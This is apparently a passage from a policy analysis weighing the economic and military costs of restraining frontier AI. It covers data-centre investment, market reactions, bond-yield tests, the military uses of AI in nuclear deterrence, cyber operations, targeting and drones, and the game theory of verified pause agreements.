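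The boom has also taken resources from other projects. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, by Furman's count, and factory construction fell 22% in a year. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, mentions businesses that can't find construction workers. If companies built fewer data centres, some construction workers would move to other projects, although not immediately.

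### What if the building stops?

Furman's model is roughly symmetric, so the end of the boom would reverse the boom's effects, but faster than they built up. If data-centre spending fell back to trend and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports a similar view from the research firm Capital Economics, which estimated in November 2026 that a retreat in AI investment would take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth. The firm expects no recession as long as demand for AI services remains strong. Data centres take a long time to build, so companies would probably finish current projects even if they planned fewer new ones. Foreign suppliers would bear much of the loss of equipment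 orders. Technology companies have also hired few people during the boom, so they have fewer jobs to cut.

Demand for AI would probably hold up at first under an agreement to restrain frontier AI, since firms could keep adopting existing models. But Capital Economics lists restrictions on data-centre development as a separate risk to investment, and a strict cap on computing power could act much like such a restriction. Even without an agreement, Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028, so a state should count only the part of the decline that restraint causes.

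Even if output in Furman's scenario were 0.5% lower from the first day and 0.75% lower throughout the second year, the two-year loss would be about 1.25% of a year's GDP, or $0.4 trillion. Unless it set off something worse, that loss would add little to the long-run cost of a two-year pause, which was about $6 trillion in the last section's middle estimate.

That is most likely to happen through the stock market. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), Chinn cites an estimate that Americans spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A $3 trillion fall in share values would then cut spending by about $80 billion, or 0.25% of GDP, which a growing economy can absorb. The 27.8% fall in McCluskey's model of a two-year pause would reduce the value of the companies it covers by about $20 trillion and cut spending by up to $540 billion, or 1.6% of GDP. That could well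 cause a recession, especially if banks and businesses became more cautious at the same time.

Some forecasters have modelled harsher outcomes. In October 2025 Oxford Economics modelled a downturn in which technology investment and share prices fell together, and put American growth in 2026 at 0.8%, as Fortune (2025) reported. In an International Monetary Fund scenario, AI disappoints investors, asset prices fall sharply across markets, and world output loses about 1.2% over two years, according to Yicai's *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？* (2026). Investors in that scenario lose faith in AI itself, whereas a pause with a known end date would give them reason to expect the profits later. The fall should therefore be smaller, but nobody has tested this.

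### The market on 14 September 2026

Share prices offer a more direct, if noisy, measure. On Saturday 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and other industry leaders soon agreed. Markets opened again on the Monday. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, recorded these changes that morning:

| Company or index | Change by mid-morning |
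|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Almost −6% |
| Intel, AMD, Marvell | −5% to −6% |
| Nvidia | More than −3% |
| Amazon | −1.6% |
| Meta | +1.4% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% |

Nvidia and the other chipmakers earn their money from data centre construction, which Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta pay for. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, expects that if AI progress slowed, the big spenders would "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their costs fell, and competing would become cheaper, since each company builds partly because its rivals do. Dan Ives, another analyst, explained the gains differently. If OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, Meta and other developers can catch up. On his account, some companies gain at others' expense, rather than by saving real resources as Luria suggests.

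Neither account turns the price changes into a cost of restraint. A share price moves with the odds of a slowdown as well as its effect:

Change in share price ≈ change in the probability of a slowdown × change in the company's value if it happens

A 3% fall in Nvidia's share price could mean that investors thought a slowdown that would cost the company 30% of its value had become 10 percentage points more likely over the weekend, or that one that would cost it 10% had become 30 points more likely. If a two-year pause would halve the value of semiconductor companies, as McCluskey assumes, a 6% fall in the index implies that investors thought such a pause had become about 12 points more likely. Luria doubted that any slowdown was coming, because no company had announced a halt to training.

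Other news also moved prices that day. Oil rose above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and investors were preparing for another rise in interest rates. All three would hurt most shares, so they may explain part of the fall in chipmakers, but they can't easily explain why Microsoft and Alphabet rose.

The split between builders and buyers is therefore the most informative result of the morning. It suggests investors did not see a slowdown as a loss for the whole industry. But even a perfect measure of lost profits would leave out most of what a state cares about, including cheaper services for customers, better medicine and a lower risk of catastrophe.

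### What would interest rates show?

Bond markets might give a broader answer, because interest rates depend on how rich people expect to be. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a test along these lines in a 2024 working paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, should rise. The standard equation is

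r = ρ + θg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. The last term, δ, is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would make savings worthless. If people fear such a catastrophe, they also save less. High rates could therefore reflect either great hopes for AI or great fear of it, a point that *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also makes. That paper used interest rates and asset prices as evidence that investors thought transformative AI unlikely.

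The table shows how strong the test is. It gives the real yield on a ten-year bond for different odds investors might give to growth jumping to 10% a year after five years. It assumes that ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and δ is zero, so ordinary growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%.

| Chance that growth jumps to 10% after five years | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 4.0% |
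| 50% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 7.0% |

If investors were sure of explosive growth, bond prices would clearly show it, but the effect of a 10% chance would be hard to distinguish from other things that move those prices.

Baker writes that the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026, and that most observers attribute this mainly to AI spending. In the table, a one-point rise corresponds to a 30% chance of explosive growth, but that figure is for a rise in real rates, and the yield Baker cites includes expected inflation. Brown reports that consumer prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier. A 5% yield would mean a real return of about 1.2% if inflation stayed at that level, or about 3% if it fell to 2%.

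The cause of the rise in interest rates is also uncertain. Baker suggests that investors may expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher in the near future. Furman links the rise to AI, but his explanation doesn't require investors to expect explosive growth. In his account, heavy spending on data centres adds demand to an economy already at full employment, so the Federal Reserve raises rates to control inflation.

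The test itself is open to several objections. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would hold rates down even if they expected the economy to boom. Investors who are confident of explosive growth may not have enough money to move the bond market. Anyone who expects to be either very rich or dead has little reason to bet on rising rates, because the winnings would be of little use to them. The test also measures only what investors believe, and they can be wrong.

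Current interest rates do suggest that bond investors as a group aren't confident that growth will reach 10% within a decade, so a government can't cite the bond market in support of the $49 trillion loss in the last section's high case. The government could still reasonably give that case a substantial minority chance.

### A company's prize and a country's gain

Companies' own estimates of what a slowdown would cost can be much higher than the loss to the country. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows why with a model in which three companies compete for a commercial prize, and the first to reach the most advanced AI has the best chance of winning it.

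Suppose three companies are competing for a prize worth $900 billion. If they are level, each has a one-third chance of winning, worth $300 billion. A company that gets a year ahead raises its chance to 55% and gains $195 billion, but its two rivals lose $195 billion between them. If all three companies are American, the country gains nothing from the change in who wins. If the rivals then speed up by a year as well, each company is back to a one-third chance, and all three face greater risks.

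Gan measures the effect as a hurdle: how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative risk of catastrophe before a company will accept it. For a company in the race, the hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff, it is only 0.25%. Most of the difference is the value of taking the prize from rivals. Another 0.5 percentage points come from each company counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

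Gan chose κ so that the companies in the model would use half their computing power for research, so the 33-fold gap is not an estimate for any real industry. If a head start mattered half as much, the companies would use only 8% for research, and the period of greatest danger would last 29 months instead of 18.

The common rule isn't a measure of national welfare either. It leaves out what customers gain from getting better AI sooner, and counting that would raise a country's hurdle above 0.25%. It also leaves out what everybody outside the companies would lose in a catastrophe, and counting that would lower the hurdle. If one of the rivals is foreign, a prize lost to that rival is also lost to the country, unless the rival slows down too.

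Whatever the exact numbers, a company that warns a pause would be ruinous may be describing what it would lose by pausing alone. To estimate the national loss, a government should ask what the company would lose if all its competitors paused at the same time.

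## How large a military advantage could frontier AI give?

A state that restrains frontier AI would also give up any military advantage that stronger AI might have given it. Opinions about that advantage range from somewhat cheaper drones to the ability to overpower every other country. The table lists the main claims, starting with the strongest.

| Claim | How AI would bring it about | Evidence so far |
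|---|---|---|
| One state can overpower all others | AI speeds up its own development, then invents weapons faster than rivals can respond | Argument and analogy |
| A nuclear power loses its ability to retaliate | AI finds hidden weapons, makes missile defence cheap or disables command networks | Engineering forecasts, Cold War history |
| Cyberattacks do broad, lasting damage | AI agents supply the expert labour that such attacks need | Tests of AI agents, the record of past attacks |
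| Armies plan and choose targets faster | AI sorts intelligence and proposes targets | Use in war, above all in Iran in 2026 |
| Cheap autonomous weapons overwhelm expensive ones | Software replaces pilots and operators | Cost figures, combat models, drones in Ukraine |

The claims get smaller towards the bottom of the table, and the evidence for them gets better.

The broadest assessment is RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026). Burdette and colleagues divide war into contests of quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They advise the US military to use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. Their assessment is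 preliminary, and nothing in their advice would let one country dominate the rest.

### A decisive strategic advantage

A state has a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead to overpower all others. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think superintelligence could provide this advantage because it would speed up all later military innovation. They compare the only country with superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They think such a country could develop a missile shield that stops an enemy from striking back, as well as weapons that nobody can foresee.

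For this to happen, a small lead in AI has to become a large lead in weapons. If AI took over AI research and made progress ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years at today's pace. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in those conditions. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticises a similar claim by Amodei, who writes that Chinese projects with a lead in AI could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

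Little of this rests on evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times as fast in the five years after AI outperforms people at most tasks. But these are opinions about the speed of research, and AI experts have no special knowledge of how research helps win wars. The Aztec analogy also overstates the role of Spanish technology, since smallpox and large numbers of local allies contributed much to the Spanish victory.

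AI is more often compared to the atomic bomb, as the Modern War Institute notes. Only the United States had the bomb from 1945 to 1949. This monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin or building its own bomb, although the American arsenal was still small.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that the leader might gain no decisive advantage if AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. Spies could also spread it. Miles Brundage, writing in RAND's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), says AI companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their models. Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by how much computing power they have to run the stolen models.

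Bauschard asks what a country would have to lead in, since one country might have the best model while another has more of the factories, robots, energy and engineers that drones need. A decisive advantage over the United States, Russia or China would also require a way to counter their nuclear weapons.

### Can AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear powers deter each other because each could still hit back after suffering a nuclear attack, an ability called a secure second strike. In the same RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection this gives. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, yet the United States can neither safely invade it nor make it give up its weapons. Fearon argues that if AI leaves second strikes intact, even massive economic growth would give a state little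 extra leverage over a nuclear-armed rival's vital interests.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most detailed case that second strikes might not survive. An attacker who wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would have to do six things at about the same time:

- keep the rival from launching as soon as it detects the attack;
- find and destroy its submarines;
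- find and destroy its mobile launchers;
- destroy its silos;
- shoot down any missiles that survive;
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks cost, not physics, has prevented all this so far, and expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The attacker could then afford large fleets of radar satellites to detect submarine wakes and underwater drones to follow the submarines, along with tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

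The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of neutralising one more enemy weapon divided by the cost of that weapon. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the ratio is 10 and missile defence is a losing strategy. If interceptors cost only $100,000, the ratio falls to 0.1 and defence becomes cheaper than attack. But that requires a hundredfold fall in price, and the tenfold fall that Pimpale predicts would only bring the ratio down to 1.

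Even a tenfold fall in costs is hard to derive from the article's figures. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up between 49% and 69% of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold fall, the rest of the spending, which includes materials and technicians, would also have to fall by 70% to 80%. Some of that spending might fall. Pimpale mentions star trackers, which measure which way a satellite is facing. They can cost over $100,000, although their parts may cost only a few thousand. Defence products also require more paperwork than commercial ones, and AI could do it. But a rival can still add decoys cheaply, and each decoy may use up an interceptor.

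Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made the case against AI enabling a disarming nuclear strike in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The attacker would have to destroy every submarine and launcher at once, because one surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 110 about once in 280 attempts. A 90% chance of destroying them all would require a 99.9% chance against each. This calculation somewhat understates the attacker's chances, because missile defence could make up for a few misses and a breakthrough in tracking would raise the odds against all the submarines together. But no attacker could rehearse the operation, so its leaders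 would have to trust a system that nobody had tested in full.

Many countermeasures are cheap. A defender can hang netting over roads, build decoy launchers, drive the real ones faster or play recorded submarine sounds underwater. Disabling the enemy's communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Fearon adds that even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb that agents had already smuggled in.

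Both sides rely heavily on judgment. Pimpale's forecast starts from real cost data, but no one has built or tested the system it describes. The sceptics have some historical evidence. The US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and 1980s, though never good enough to destroy them all. But the Soviets were slow to adapt, so a defender can't count on reacting in time.

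Fearon and the RAND team also draw on computer science. Combining data from many sensors is an "NP-hard" problem, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This argument is limited, because the cases that matter in a real ocean may be easier than the worst ones. A simpler and more convincing argument is that no AI can analyse information that its sensors never collected.

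The sceptics are probably right about the next few years, because an attacker would need years to build the satellites and interceptors, and rivals would see many of them being deployed. They are less sure about very rapid AI progress. Lalwani says a "fast takeoff", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could change the calculation, and the forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would then only buy time for a country without comparable AI. Long before anyone can take away their deterrent, states that fear losing it may also build more warheads or prepare to launch sooner.

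### Strategic cyberattack

Attackers have almost always used cyberattacks for limited, tactical purposes, although theorists have long expected them to cripple whole countries. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that this is because attackers can't confidently predict what an attack will do, face complex secrecy rules, and don't have enough experts for large-scale attacks. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to help with all three problems, especially the shortage of experts. The account of past attacks is based on publicly known operations, and the claims about AI agents are a forecast.

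RAND's tests give the forecast some support. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that the AI of April 2026 made offensive hacking much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, AI's help produced no statistically significant improvement, and people almost never solved the harder challenges even with it.

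If novices can now do this, though, so can weaker states and criminals. A leading state gains a military advantage only if its agents are much better than everybody else's or its own networks are much harder to break into. The RAND team that studied four competitions is fairly optimistic about defence. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the team thinks AI could write software with far fewer flaws, which would leave attackers less to exploit. But an enemy who took over a country's AI security monitor could move freely through its network. The subtitle of the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders. That order is plausible because attack tools work at once and governments take years to replace old software.

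Fearon considers a case in which only one side can find every intruder in its own networks and disable the other side's communications and sensors. This could greatly strengthen that side's conventional forces in the short run, though Fearon doesn't know whether the case is realistic. The damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would need troops, ships and missiles ready to exploit it. If both sides had broken into each other's systems, neither could be sure its own would work, which Fearon thinks might make both more reluctant to start a war.

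### Targeting in the Iran war

Most of the evidence from actual combat concerns targeting. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that combines intelligence with command and control. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with its help, and 13,000 within a month. The monthly total averages about 430 a day, less than half the first day's rate.

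These numbers don't measure how much AI contributed. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same aircraft and missiles would have hit with human analysts alone, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. The strikes also didn't decide the war. Almost nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

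On the first day a strike hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). EconoTimes also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so AI's part in the strike remains in dispute.

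*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to an intelligence record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed. People made mistakes like this long before AI, but an army that strikes more targets each day will make more of them. If 1% of records are out of date and nobody catches the errors, an army that strikes 50 targets a day makes such a mistake every other day, and one that strikes 1,000 makes ten a day. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence.

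Better planning might matter more than faster targeting. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a trap in which an attractive move turns out badly only many decisions later. If the trap closes at the twelfth decision, a staff that can reliably plan ten steps ahead will walk into it, while one that can plan thirteen steps ahead can avoid it or set it. A modest improvement in AI could therefore suddenly make an army much more capable. The argument applies less well to war than to chess, because commanders often don't know where the forces are. The RAND team expects mission command to survive for a similar reason, since headquarters and front-line units each know things the other doesn't, and AI makes both more capable without closing that gap.

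### Cheap autonomous mass

AI can also make weapons cheap enough to lose. The RAND study illustrates this with the Lanchester square law, a formula from the First World War that rates a force's strength as

strength = lethality of each unit × (number of units)²

Numbers count for more than quality here, because a larger force has more shooters and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. In ScienceBlog's summary, 300 advanced autonomous fighters face 950 simpler drones, and each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

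RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as an autonomous aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 drones cost as much as 202 fighters. For forces of equal total cost to be evenly matched, each fighter would have to be about 22 times as lethal as a drone, which is the square of the 4.7-to-1 ratio in numbers. The German Me 262 jet of the Second World War was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51, and RAND doubts that anyone could do much better against a sophisticated opponent.

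The square law, which favors the cheaper swarm, assumes that all the drones can fight at once. If they arrive a few at a time, Lanchester's linear law fits better. It multiplies lethality by the number of units without squaring that number, and the fighters then win with a score of 2,700 to the swarm's 950. ScienceBlog's claim that the swarm wins "every time" is therefore too strong. The model also leaves out range, bases, supplies and jamming.

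Jamming has mattered a great deal in Ukraine. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, reported after a visit that people still piloted most drones remotely, so both armies jammed the radio links. A drone that can steer itself for the last part of its flight doesn't need a link for that part. If jamming stopped seven drones in ten and onboard guidance halved that loss, the number getting through would rise from 3 to 6.5 in ten, a bigger gain than doubling the fleet would give. Scharre's account is two years old, and self-guided drones are surely more common now, but there are few good public figures on how much the guidance helps.

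Both armies in Ukraine use drones heavily, and neither has gained a decisive advantage from them. Fearon credits drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helping Ukraine hold up Russian advances. In general, Fearon expects better surveillance and targeting to favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. If that is right, cheap autonomous weapons would make it easier for states to hold territory than to take it.

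### How much of this used frontier models?

Very little of the drone war relied on frontier AI. Pruet and colleagues distinguish frontier systems, which plan and reason across many fields, from narrow tools for tasks such as image recognition and the last phase of targeting. Drone guidance is a narrow tool, and it has to run on a small chip without a network connection. Most military AI works only online, according to The Cipher Brief, which says the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud and so can't build them into weapons. The US Army is developing AI that works when an enemy cuts communications, but the project is at an early stage.

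Frontier models may have played some part in the Iran war. Anthropic was the first company to put such models on classified American networks, and Maven was reportedly running Claude during the war, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. Language models can summarise reports and answer analysts' questions, which probably saves time, but nobody has separated their effect from that of Maven's other software.

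Restraint would leave nearly all of this in place. Armies could keep Maven and the models it already uses. MIRI's draft agreement would require no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP, and a vision model small enough for a drone probably takes much less computing power than that to train. A state would mainly give up the chance of the larger advantages, which depend on models that don't exist yet. A cap at today's level would leave the hacking agents of April 2026 in use, but would block more capable ones that might do strategic damage.

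### Do armies adopt AI too slowly for a lead to matter?

Estimates in The Cipher Brief put Chinese open models three to seven months behind the best American ones. The article calls this lead "effectively meaningless" militarily because armed forces take years to absorb AI. It offers no data for that claim, but others with experience of military organisations agree. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on assimilation, and compared an army that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, likewise expects AI's effect on the military balance to depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as the technology.

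Fearon argues that even if an AI had a brilliant idea for drone swarms, people would still need time to build factories, settle thousands of small design questions and train units to use the result, with different parts of the organisation disagreeing at every stage.

Slow adoption doesn't make a lead worthless, however. If L is how many months earlier state A gets a model, and T is how long each state takes to put it into service, then

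months that A is ahead in the field = L + T(B) − T(A)

If state A gets a model six months before state B and both take four years to field it, A keeps its six-month lead. If B takes only three years, B ends up six months ahead. Slow procurement can therefore easily erase a lead of a few months, which supports the article's underlying point. A six-month lead is also worth much more if models improve a great deal in that time.

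Those who expect a decisive advantage reply that AI will speed up the whole process. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had first deployed.

Faster research shortens only part of the time it takes to field a new weapon, though. Suppose a weapon takes 20 years, with 8 spent on research and design and 12 on building, testing and training. Doing the research and design ten times as fast cuts the total to 12.8 years. To cut it to two years, AI would have to make building, testing and training ten times as fast too. Advanced robots might make that possible, but then the state's industry would matter as much as its models. Fearon suspects that AI's most important military effect may come from whoever uses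 it to make weapons factories far more efficient.

Cyber operations are the most likely to avoid the delay. An attack program needs no factory, and a small specialist unit can use a new model within days, without retraining an army. The attacker still needs access to the target's networks, and Winter-Levy notes that keeping that access for long risks discovery. So a lead of a few months could well matter in cyber operations at the start of a war. Elsewhere it probably matters little, unless AI research speeds up enough to turn a lead of months into one of years.

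### Why military advantage has no agreed price

None of these assessments puts a dollar value on military advantage. Economists can value lost output using market prices, but deterrence has no market price. Defence budgets don't solve this problem because they record only what a state spends on its forces, and the value of what those forces prevent could be much higher or lower.

In principle, a military advantage is worth the change it makes in the chance or outcome of a war, multiplied by what is at stake. Suppose a war would cost a country $10 trillion. An advantage that cut the yearly chance of that war from 2% to 1% would be worth $100 billion a year. If it instead made rivals feel threatened and raised the chance to 3%, it would cost $100 billion a year. Nobody can measure such probabilities to within a percentage point, or even be sure whether an advantage would raise or lower them.

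The value of a military advantage also doesn't rise smoothly with its size. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea but still can't invade it without risking nuclear retaliation, and another thousand would change almost nothing. A system that could destroy every North Korean nuclear weapon at once would remove that risk.

Analysts therefore compare other things:

| Measure | What it compares | What it leaves out |
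|---|---|---|
| Cost-exchange ratio | The cost of stopping a weapon and the cost of the weapon | Whether either works in a real war |
| Lanchester models | Two forces' numbers and lethality | Supplies, jamming, surprise |
| National Inference Compute | How much AI output of a given quality each country can sustain | How well its armed forces use it |
| Compute Mobilization Latency | How quickly each country can turn its computing power to national purposes | What it would do with that power |

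Pruet and colleagues propose the two computing measures, which would be fairly easy to track. These measures would show who has more AI to use, but not how much difference that makes in a war.

An ordinary military improvement from AI can be valued roughly at its replacement cost, which is what a state would have to pay for the same gain without AI. The US Defense Department planned to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025. If future models doubled what that money achieves, matching the gain without AI would cost at least another $140 billion a year, and probably more, since extra research spending usually brings smaller returns. Over a two-year pause, that comes to about $0.3 trillion, which is small compared with the $6 trillion in the middle estimate of lost output. This method cannot value a decisive advantage, because no amount of spending could buy one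 without AI.

Governments and companies often treat security as a limit on how much they can slow AI development, and they measure that limit in time. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. Estimates in The Cipher Brief put that lead at three to seven months, which would be the limit unless China also slowed down.

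## Do leading and trailing states give up the same things?

Amodei's limit on how far democracies can slow down is about relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rivals. A state that stops alone weakens relative to its rivals every month. If the leading states stop together, each keeps roughly the position it had, and the main military risk is that one of them cheats.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

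Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes the choice as a game between two countries, each of which either pauses or advances. The table shows what a country gets in each case, in arbitrary units.

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Without inspections, both therefore race and get a payoff of 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. Compared with both racing, a country gets 0.4 less if it pauses alone and 1.5 more if both pause.

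The payoffs combine the chance of surviving, the cost of development and "strategic control", which is measured relative to the other country. A country that advances alone gets all the control, and otherwise the two share it equally. Gan assumes that control is worth four times as much as everything else a country would get from surviving, and admits that no evidence guides the choice. The choice matters because, with the other numbers unchanged, a secret advance leaves a country better off only if control is worth more than twice as much as everything else. Two governments that cared mainly about their own growth and safety would have little reason to cheat.

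### How long would a rival need to catch up?

In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress by learning from the leader's work. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

If the leader pauses, a follower that relies on copying can take longer to catch up than its initial speed suggests, because it has less to copy as the gap narrows. In a simplified example, the leader stops when it is 100 units ahead, and the follower is gaining 16.7 units a month, 13.3 by copying and 3.4 through its own research. At that speed, the follower would close the gap in six months. But if copying slows in proportion to the gap, the follower closes only 69 units in that time and needs another six months to close the last 31.

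On these numbers Amodei's limit is too strict, since a country with a six-month lead could stop for almost a year before anyone overtook it. It could also slow down almost indefinitely and stay in front with less than 1% of its computing power on research, because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. But its lead would shrink to almost nothing, and it would have no time to respond if the follower sped up.

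Under an agreement, the gap stays open as long as both countries comply, but the time a cheating country would need to close it falls as more chips arrive. A secret programme that starts 24 months into the pause has four times the research capacity of one that starts at the beginning, and catches up in 5.74 months.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection to deter it, as a share of what each country gains from the agreement |
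|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 57% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 67% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 80% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 97% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 120% |

When a country has less time to respond to cheating, inspectors must find it faster, which makes inspection more expensive. After month 18.9, inspection costs more than the agreement is worth to either side, and both would rather race. The agreement would hold until at least month 31.8 if inspection cost half as much, but neither country would sign it if inspection cost twice as much. A country that needs two months to restart its own programme can rely on the agreement only until month 10.9.

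To deter cheating at the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32% chance of finding a secret programme in time, because a country that is caught ends up with 1.0 instead of 2.5. A defence ministry would probably want better odds. Raising the chance to 90% would take about six times as much inspection and cost more than three times what the agreement is worth.

None of these dates is a forecast. Nobody has measured how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Gan worked backwards to the 81% from the AI Futures Project's judgements that the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months. In the simplified version, with the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%.

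Twelve months may be too generous. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. On Gan's assumption about how computing power speeds up research, a follower with a fifth of the leader's chips would do its own research at about 45% of the leader's speed, instead of 13%. In Gan's closest case, where the figure is 42%, the follower catches up in 7.6 months and the agreement holds only until month 2.5. National totals are a rough guide, since both countries' chips are spread over many companies and uses, but they suggest that a real agreement would need cheaper inspection than the main scenario allows for.

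The length of the pause also matters. Semafor described Plan A's pause as lasting a couple of years, but in Gan's account it runs from 2035 to 2040. In the main scenario, voluntary cooperation would end within two years. A term committing both countries to the same safety research would extend it to month 25.5, because pausing together would then be safer and worth more. Gan leaves out repeated renewal, which could make cooperation easier, and false alarms, which could make it harder. Gan also leaves out the secrets that inspections reveal, which may worry a government more than the cost of inspections.

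### The leader and the close follower

If the agreement lets others catch up, a leading state gives up its lead and the rents that come with it. Rents are the profits above the ordinary return that a company can earn while nobody else sells anything as good. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note based on a workshop with outside experts, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) expect these rents to go disproportionately to the firms and countries that use AI most intensively.

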